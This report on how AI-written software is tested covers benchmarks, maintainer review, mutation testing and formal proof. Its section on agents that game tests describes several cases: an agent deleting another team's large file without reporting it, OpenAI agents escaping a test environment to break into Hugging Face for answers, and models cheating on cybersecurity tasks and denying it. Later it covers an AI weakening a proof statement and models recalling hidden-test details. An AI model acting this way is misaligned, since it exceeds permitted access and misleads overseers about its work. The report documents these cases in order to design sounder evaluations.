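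Mutation testing measures how much a set of tests misses. A tool makes one small change to a working program and reruns the tests. The altered program, called a "mutant", is caught if any test fails and survives if they all pass. Suppose a rental shop charges for an extra day when a customer returns a drill after 5 p.m. The original code checks whether the return time is later than 5 p.m., and the mutant checks whether it is 5 p.m. or later. Tests with returns at 4 p.m. and 6 p.m. give the same results for both programs. The results differ only for a return at exactly 5 p.m., so the mutant survives until the testers add a test for that time.

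The tool repeats this hundreds of times. If it makes 500 mutants and the tests catch 410, the raw score is 82%. Some survivors behave exactly like the original, so no test could catch them. If there are 20 of those, the adjusted score is 410/480, or 85%, and each of the other 70 survivors marks a gap in the tests. Thoughtworks recommends the technique for unfamiliar code written by AI. For an acceptance test, it makes sense to mutate the human teams' programs before the AI has delivered anything. Mutation testing can only alter code that exists, however, so if the builders and testers both forgot a feature, the score can still be perfect. A list that matches every requirement to at least one test covers that case.

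Memorised answers cause a different kind of error, since the software may be fine but the test result will not carry over to other projects. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of how Etcd, a data store, implements a published method called Raft. Claude essentially returned the description from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. An evaluator can look for memorisation by giving the firm some unusual rules, such as late fees that depend on a tool's weight, and seeing whether the AI does much worse on those than on the standard features. New projects with private tests also help.

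### Agents that game the test

An AI can also pass by cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The benchmark counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

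InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes the comparison between models more trustworthy. The rates may differ on a commercial software project, but even low rates add up over many projects. At 4.1% per project, an AI would have a 44% chance of cheating at least once in 14 projects, compared with 11% at a rate of 0.8%.

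The acceptance tests for the tool-hire website should run somewhere the AI cannot reach, and the evaluators should log the AI's network traffic. Putting the tests in a folder marked private is not enough. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Asking the AI whether it cheated is not reliable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

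Testers can also look for signs of gaming in the program itself. A program may give the right late fee for the three dates in the sample tests and the wrong fee for every other date. To catch this, the testers can write two versions of each test, with different names, dates and amounts, and show the builders only one. A program that works in general should do about equally well on both. A much lower score on the hidden version suggests that the AI wrote its code to fit the samples.

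A milder version of this problem arises when an AI writes its own tests, because, like a human developer, it tends to repeat in them any misreading of a requirement. The evaluator should let the AI write any number of tests but count none of them towards acceptance. Practitioners at the Thoughtworks retreat preferred small, purpose-built test rigs to general testing frameworks, partly because the rigs produce simple output that people can review and an agent cannot easily game.

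### AI as the QA department

Firms have a reason to let AI check software as well as write it, since checking now limits how much they can release. Whether this works depends mainly on whether the AI that checks the software makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

Suppose the AI builder gets 1 requirement in 100 wrong, an AI checker misses 10% of faults, and the builder repairs everything the checker finds. If their errors are independent, 1 requirement in 1,000 is still wrong after checking, and a 60-requirement project is free of faults 94% of the time. If the checker is instead a copy of the same model and misreads the specification in the same places, so it misses 80% of the builder's faults, the project is free of faults only 62% of the time. The checker's report would look at least as reassuring in the second case, because it would list fewer defects.

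Some safeguards seem to help. Thoughtworks describes a team that combined ordinary rule-based code checkers with a panel of three AI models as judges. The share of changes good enough to merge at the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%. This is a practitioner's account of one team, and it doesn't separate the panel's effect from that of the rule-based checkers.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A function counted as finished only when an agent that had not written it judged the work sound, and 4,071 functions have passed. The agents also ran each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. This second check is probably more important, because it can catch misunderstandings that the agents share.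 The tool-hire firm has no existing program to compare with the AI's website, but the human teams' versions could partly serve instead. A person should check any booking for which the AI's website and both human ones give different answers.

Holding AI checkers to a standard that people have never met would be unfair. Nobody at the Thoughtworks retreat could cite figures for how many defects manual code review catches. An evaluator can measure how well human and AI testers detect defects by planting, say, 40 known defects in one of the human-written versions and counting how many each group finds. Planted defects may be easier to find than an AI's own misreadings of a specification, so the evaluator should also have human testers examine a random sample of the software that the AI checker approved. If they keep finding serious faults, the AI checker's approval cannot replace the firm's QA.

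### Formal proof as the strictest test

Every test described so far tries particular inputs. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has some stated property for every permitted input. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test can establish that a bug exists, while a proof makes a claim about all cases. For example, a proof could show that no sequence of bookings ever reserves one cement mixer twice, which no finite number of test bookings could do.

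Proof also suits AI unusually well because a small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects anything invalid. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. No one has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, so a blind spot shared by two models cannot let a bad proof through.

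Until recently, the obstacle to formal verification was the amount of expert work it required. The proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. It automatically turned these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input could cause the crash. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs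 that fuzzing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from 123 libraries. They show that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. They don't show that the libraries are free of bugs, because a library that read every file wrongly but never crashed could satisfy this guarantee. In QA terms, Claude proved that the programs meet one important non-functional requirement. OpenNET also reports a stronger result, in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to the published standard for its format.

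Google DeepMind has proved more elaborate properties of code from the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 million lines of proof that the code provides its main security guarantees, for example that an attacker who breaks in today cannot read yesterday's messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library. The proofs also depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proof checker takes as given. If those lines are wrong, the proofs may not establish the intended security properties.

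A program that has been proved correct can still have bugs in code the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes testing a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. One of the program's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran the program more than 105 million times on hostile inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified code that opens archives, and it found a memory error in the underlying Lean system, which every such program relies on. The theorem alone also doesn't require compression to make files smaller, so a program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it.

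A proof cannot show that the specification was right, because the checker only tests whether a conclusion follows from the definitions it is given. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, describe an AI that was asked to formalise a false step in algebra: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The AI's version made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. An AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement in this way instead of reporting a bug.

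AI is getting better at writing specifications, but results vary a lot by task. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark, and the benchmark's own check also accepted 81.3%. Real systems are much harder. Tolmach and Klaus cite a comparison in which leading models' descriptions of existing software scored nearly 100% on grammar but around 46% on matching what the code did. They also cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications, so a second AI is not yet a dependable way to catch these errors.

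For the tool-hire firm, writing a formal specification would have some value even before anyone proved anything. If one requirement is that every customer pays the standard late fee and another is that managers can waive it, an attempt to satisfy both will fail and expose the conflict, which only the firm can resolve. Keles adds that correctness becomes harder to define as software gets closer to its users, and that nobody has a formula for a good user interface. The firm could reasonably ask for proofs about deposits, double bookings and access to customers' data, but it would still need people to test whether a builder with muddy hands can reserve a drill on his phone.

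## How often AI code changes pass tests and then human review

An acceptance test like the one for the tool-hire website is expensive, so most published evidence about AI coding concerns single changes to existing projects. Benchmarks usually judge a change by running automatic tests on it. A few researchers have also asked the project's maintainers whether they would accept the change, and found them much harder to satisfy than the tests.

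### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

From 2024 until early 2026, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature) that a developer later resolved with a pull request. In one issue, the login code in Django, a toolkit for building websites, queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username.

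Evaluators start from the Django code before the fix and build the task much as Alibaba's Qwen Team builds its training tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model is given the issue text but not the tests used to check its edits. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The others pass both before and after the original fix, so they act as regression tests. The model solves the problem only if its version passes all the tests, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

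OpenAI selected the 500 problems from an older, messier collection. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, 93 developers helped screen the problems, and three of them checked each one for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were still faulty, but that estimate was too low.

### Why the benchmark lost its value

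In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other companies to do the same. It had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one problem import a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the problem description. One pull request to a mathematics library had fixed three bugs. The benchmark's description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

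The second problem was memorisation. The projects are public, so AI companies train their models on them, including the fixes. When OpenAI gave its GPT-5.2 model a fragment of the issue about Django's login code, the model reproduced the exact fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix of another issue when given only its identification number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from a third issue word for word.

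Memorisation is especially helpful on the faulty problems because it can supply details missing from the description. One set of tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the issue did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django and added it because the hidden tests would probably check for it.

These faults make high scores hard to interpret. OpenAI's percentage works out to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 95.0%. A model with that score fails only 25 problems, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It could have guessed some of those solutions from a project's conventions, but OpenAI's engineers had judged such problems extremely difficult or impossible to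 solve as written.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers reviewed separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

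This audit also found errors in the AI's favour. Some tests barely checked the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the fault the engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, adding or subtracting the share of broken tasks would not correct a score.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

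Even flawless tests would miss much of what a maintainer looks for. To measure how much this matters, METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests, in a study published in March 2026. The maintainers came from three SWE-bench Verified projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). The problems were small, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

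The AI models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025) and included OpenAI's GPT-5. The maintainers, who did not know who had written each change, either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave their main reason. METR's main analysis covers changes that passed the benchmark's tests and counts every change that failed them as a rejection. That seems fair, because a separate check of 27 problems found only one where a valid fix had failed the tests.

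Reviewers disagree with one another, and a strict one would make any programmer look bad, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already reviewed and merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these and would have sent the rest back for revision.

METR uses this 68% as its baseline and divides the AI's acceptance rates by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 0.34/0.68, or 50%, meaning half the rate for human changes. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Working backwards from these two gaps gives the approximate averages behind them:

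| Measure | Average across the five models |
|---|---|
| Changes that passed the automatic tests | 57.6% |
| Changes that maintainers would merge | 22.7% |
| The same, divided by the 68% human baseline | 33.4% |

The adjustment is reasonable but rough, because it rests on only 47 human changes. The true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. Still, the gap is too large for strict reviewing to explain, and it appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

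### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to do its basic job. Poor quality includes wordy code and ignoring the project's conventions. The other two reasons are more troubling, because these changes had passed every test. In some cases the bug was still there and the tests had not caught it.

The reasons for failure changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 was hardly more likely to satisfy a maintainer than 3.7 Sonnet, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. A forecaster who looked only at maintainers' decisions would have missed this progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly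 on quality, so test results alone would have understated its progress. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR sees only weak evidence that the gap grows over time. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed. The evidence that a gap exists is much stronger, and the gap also appears in METR's time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

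The comparison was unfair to the AI because each agent had only one attempt, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR says better prompting could probably fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing. The QA threshold allows as much rework as a human team would need, so some of these rejections would not count as failures under it.

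Many of the rejected changes that had passed the tests probably needed more than minor cleanup, though. METR also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being mergeable. Counting every change that was more than 80% of the way there as a success reduced the unadjusted gap only from 34.9 to 23.8 percentage points.

Other conditions helped the AI. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, though they would normally expect tests in a pull request, and removed stray debugging files before the review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they usually run. The study's largest limitation now is that its newest model is over a year old. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests and still fail review, but it is a poor estimate of how often the models of December 2026 would pass review.

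### How FrontierCode grades a change

FrontierCode is the best-known attempt to test newer models against a maintainer's standards. Its creator, Cognition, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are short, so the AI has to work out much of what the maintainer wants from the existing code.

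The maintainer turns their standards into a list of criteria. Failing a "blocker" would stop a merge, while meeting the other criteria earns points for quality. Automatic tests check whether the change works and breaks nothing else. Since many correct solutions are possible, an AI model can adapt the tests to the agent's names and code structure. A script checks that the change stays within a size limit and touches only permitted files. Another AI model reviews the code's style and design.

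FrontierCode can also grade the tests that the agent writes. It runs them on the old, faulty code, where a test that detects the fault should fail. This takes little effort and checks something that METR's reviewers had to ignore.

In one task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so an ordinary test of it would have passed. But if somebody later changed the function to, for example, send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a reason to block the change.

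To find weaknesses in the criteria, each task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution and tries to make it pass. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, to check that it passes. These checks address both errors that OpenAI found in older benchmarks, but criteria that rely on an AI judge can still give wrong results when the judge makes a mistake.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps this method and raises the standard. The tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance improvements. The standard solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition also puts more weight on thoroughness. If the description mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in closely related code, the agent should fix both.

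The stricter criteria separated models that had looked similar:

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

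The 49.1% score is a weighted average of points, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. A change that fails any blocker gets zero, and one that clears them all gets credit for the criteria it meets. The share of changes that clear every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. If those changes earned 85% of the available points on average, for example, the share would be 0.491/0.85, or about 58%.

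A human contributor would probably not score 100% either. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes, and in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0's tasks the standard solution differs from the one the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the originals. There is no human score under the same rules, so Fable 5.2's 49.1% does not measure how close it is to a professional developer.

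Scores on FrontierCode are lower than on older benchmarks partly because of the choice of tasks, not only because of human standards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, but the second figure covers only the 50 hardest of the 150 tasks in FrontierCode's first version. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on those 50 and 51.8% on all 150, so the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the strictness of the grading.

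Both benchmarks use open-source projects, while most software that companies commission is private. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used ten tasks from companies' private code, such as billing correctly or calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%. The solutions aren't on the public internet, so models are less likely to have memorised them, but ten tasks are too few to represent business software.

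### Merged changes in real projects

Records from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, seem much more favorable. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code across six model upgrades in 2026. Before the upgrades, developers who later switched to the new model were already getting about 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week.

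This does not contradict METR, because hardly anyone but the author reviewed the work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The wait before merging was typically under half an hour. These merges show that a developer was satisfied with the AI's work, but they are not comparable to approval by an independent QA department.

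Hua's main experiment relied on a US export control directive that, in June 2026, made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored almost 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. Hua found no change in the share reverted within 30 days.

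The merge rate may not have risen because developers mostly gave the agents work that the older model could already do, which is the explanation Hua favours. A rate near 95% also leaves little room for improvement, although the share of changes merged within an hour started at around 75% and did not increase either. Hua's result shows that forecasters should not convert an 11-point benchmark gain into 11% more finished work, though the better model may still have been better at hard tasks.

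Projects also skip review more often for some kinds of changes than for others. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that merge some changes without review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their tidying of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human changes ranged from 8% to 14%. Maintainers may be saving their attention for riskier work, but unreviewed tests are also risky because later changes will have to pass them.

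A rejection also doesn't always mean the code was bad. A project may turn down good code because somebody else has already fixed the bug or because the maintainers no longer want the feature. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 rejected agent pull requests, a third of which had no visible reason for the rejection.

Defects found after the merge are closer to what QA is supposed to prevent. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed bugs in the same files within 30 days, then checked whether each one corrected a fault in the earlier change. About 23% of merged agent changes had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Counting any later bug fix in the same file could therefore overstate the number of faulty changes about fivefold.

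When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents with people over the same, shorter period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes and 2.3% of humans' needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent that made the original change.

These agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the current rate could be much lower. It could also be higher if developers now give agents harder work and check it less. The count leaves out faults that nobody noticed within a month. It also doesn't separate critical faults, such as a lost payment, from minor ones, such as a misspelt label, and a QA department would want to know how many were critical.

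### What a test score covers

A passing result on these benchmarks covers some of the checks in ordinary QA and omits others:

| Check | SWE-bench Verified | METR's maintainers | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change does what the issue asked | Tests | Tests and reading | Tests and an AI judge |
| Existing features still work | Tests | Tests and reading | Tests |
| The AI's own tests are useful | No | No | Yes |
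| The code is easy to maintain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Speed and security | Only if a test covers them | If the reviewer notices | In some tasks |
| The whole system works for its users | No | No | No |
| The AI can correct rejected work | No | No | No |

The automatic test score is therefore mainly evidence of verification, and only for small changes that someone else has already described. For the models METR studied, maintainers would have accepted about 58 changes for every 100 that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often maintainers reject human work. That ratio may not hold for newer models, but a forecaster who has only a test score should assume that noticeably fewer changes would pass review.

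The QA threshold also differs from a maintainer's review. A firm that orders a tool-hire website may never read its code, so it might accept software that a maintainer would reject for clumsy design, and discover the cost only when it orders the next feature. But the firm will try to rent a drill from start to finish, which requires hundreds of pieces of code to work together, whereas a maintainer reviewing a 17-line fix starts with a program that already works.

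## Whole programs built from a written specification

A few benchmarks from 2026 come much closer to what the tool-hire firm would order. The AI gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has to return a complete working program. The best agents now often succeed, particularly when the specification is precise or an existing program provides the correct answers.

### From a requirements document to a finished program

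Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, turned 17 open-source projects into specifications for an AI agent to build from. The projects include a one-time password generator, a toolkit for building command-line programs and a navigation filter, which estimates a position from noisy sensor readings. For each project, AI models read the original code and drafted a requirements document and an "interface contract", which fixes the names of the functions and commands users will call. The agent designs everything else. Fixing the names avoids a problem in SWE-bench Verified, where correct solutions could fail for choosing different ones.

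One requirement for a program that reads settings files is that users can change how it handles decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. The test selects exact decimals, then checks that the program returns 0.1 as exactly 0.1, instead of the close approximation computers normally store, and that whole numbers are unaffected.

The agent has two hours and cannot see the tests or visit sites that host code. Once it submits, a script copies its work to a separate offline environment and runs the tests, often several hundred of them. If any test fails, the agent scores zero for that project.

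OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working in the company's Codex harness, completed 15 of the 17 projects, taking about 15 minutes and $4.74 per project on average. On the other two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 14 projects in a harness called OpenCode. Each model completed three fewer in a second harness, but each combination of model and harness had only one run per project, so some of that difference may be luck.

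A customer might well have accepted some of the near misses, depending on what the failed tests covered. Twelve failures could mean a few odd inputs or a navigation filter too faulty to use. A customer would also have sent back a list of defects, a step that Zero2Repo doesn't include. Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, 95 of the 121 failed attempts that reached full testing passed at least 90% of the tests, so one round of rework would probably have raised the scores considerably.

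In other respects these commissions are easier than real ones. Every requirement describes something that a finished program already does, whereas the tool-hire firm's analysts have no finished program to describe. The benchmark's creators also revised each specification until they found no more defects in review. The first 11 projects are so well known that their code was very likely in the models' training data. With only 17 projects, 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 64% to 98%, even on projects of exactly this kind.

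The closest benchmark to the tool-hire website comes from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing it to an agent. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes 17 web products modelled on widely used software. An AI agent builds each product through a series of about 14 feature requests. Another agent then operates the finished product through a browser, following an average of 32 test plans. The product passes only if it passes every plan.

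The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. As with the 60 requirements, small failure rates compound. A model that passes each plan 98% of the time has about a 52% chance of passing 32 independent plans. The 65% is below the 80% pass rate suggested earlier for the QA threshold, though a human team would also have had a chance to fix its defects. Over three releases of one model family, the share of working builds on the publicly released products rose from 3% to 53%, and the cost per build fell by more than half.

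Benchmark programs are getting larger too. In *NL2Repo-Pro*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to build 150 libraries from an overview plus a specification for each feature. The median original library has 74,000 lines of code, over seven times the length in Marcus's bet.

### Rebuilding a program that already exists

Other benchmarks give the agent a finished program to copy, which it can run but whose code it can't read. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) compares running the program to a developer asking a product manager what should happen when a user does something. The program's responses are always immediate and consistent. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, four leading models spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program.

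ProgramBench has 200 programs, from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The median program has about 8,600 lines of code and 770 hidden tests. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested rebuilt any program perfectly. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

Yet the same model scored 56% on a similar benchmark when Epoch AI and METR released it, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* covers 25 programs, including interpreters, compression tools and software for biologists. The model must rebuild each program so that it produces exactly the same text as the original on every test.

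The programs differ, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the working conditions probably explain much of the gap. MirrorCode shows the agent about two-thirds of the tests and lets it run them as often as it likes. It also allows far more work. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 averaged $3.81 and 93 model calls per program. The limit was 1,000 steps, so it apparently tended to stop long before it had to. In a single run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks, the AI worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Better models matter as well. Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

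Opus 4.7 also rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of gotree's 2,001 tests, failing one unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. They did not solve the task under the benchmark's rule, but few customers would reject software over a defect like that.

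The models probably saw the code of many of the original programs in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

Video games offer an unplanned benchmark. Hobbyists have long tried to recover the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, often so that the games can run on new machines. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that hobbyists were using AI for work that used to take volunteer teams years. On 15 October, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work.

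TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) attributes the success to automatic checking against the original. In the strictest form of the hobby, the rebuilt code must compile into exactly the same machine code as the original game. When it doesn't, the agent can see which part differs, change the code and try again. Few studios have published their source code, so an agent is less likely to be reproducing memorized code.

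These projects are good evidence that AI can work on large commercial programs, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed, since people publicise finished games more than abandoned ones. The agents also never had to decide how a game should play, because the machine code already contained every rule, including those the original designers left undocumented.

### Why easy checking makes such a difference

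Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the general argument in 2026, before most of these results appeared. He distinguishes software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify from the rest, and focuses especially on those that need no ideas beyond what is already on the internet. Typical examples involve only the command line and have a precise specification or a simple measure of success, such as speed.

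On 1 March 2026, he tentatively estimated AI's 50% time horizon on these tasks at between a month and several years of human work, if the AI could spend about as much as a person would cost. That was around twenty times its time horizon on METR's broader set of tasks. He had expected the ratio to be about four.

Greenblatt's evidence included a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself, and two very large projects of his own that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for his projects, then left the agents mostly alone. He estimated that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One program matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Both had low-quality code, and neither sounds ready to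 pass a customer's QA. Greenblatt did not name the projects, so outsiders cannot check his estimates.

According to Greenblatt, the agents succeed because they can build a test suite and use it to check their work. An agent writing a compiler might collect a thousand small programs and record what each should print. It writes a first version, finds that 600 tests fail, fixes the most common fault and runs them all again. It can repeat this for days. A poor early decision rarely ruins the project because some test will eventually expose it. Several AIs can write tests separately, so that one misreading of the specification doesn't affect the whole suite.

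This works only if the tests take few resources to run and the agent can improve the program a little at a time. Programs that coordinate many computers or depend on a clever algorithm are harder to build this way, because an agent may have to understand the whole design before any single change helps.

Checks that are easy to run also help in training, but Greenblatt separates tasks the AI can check by itself from tasks that only its developers can readily check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second group to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

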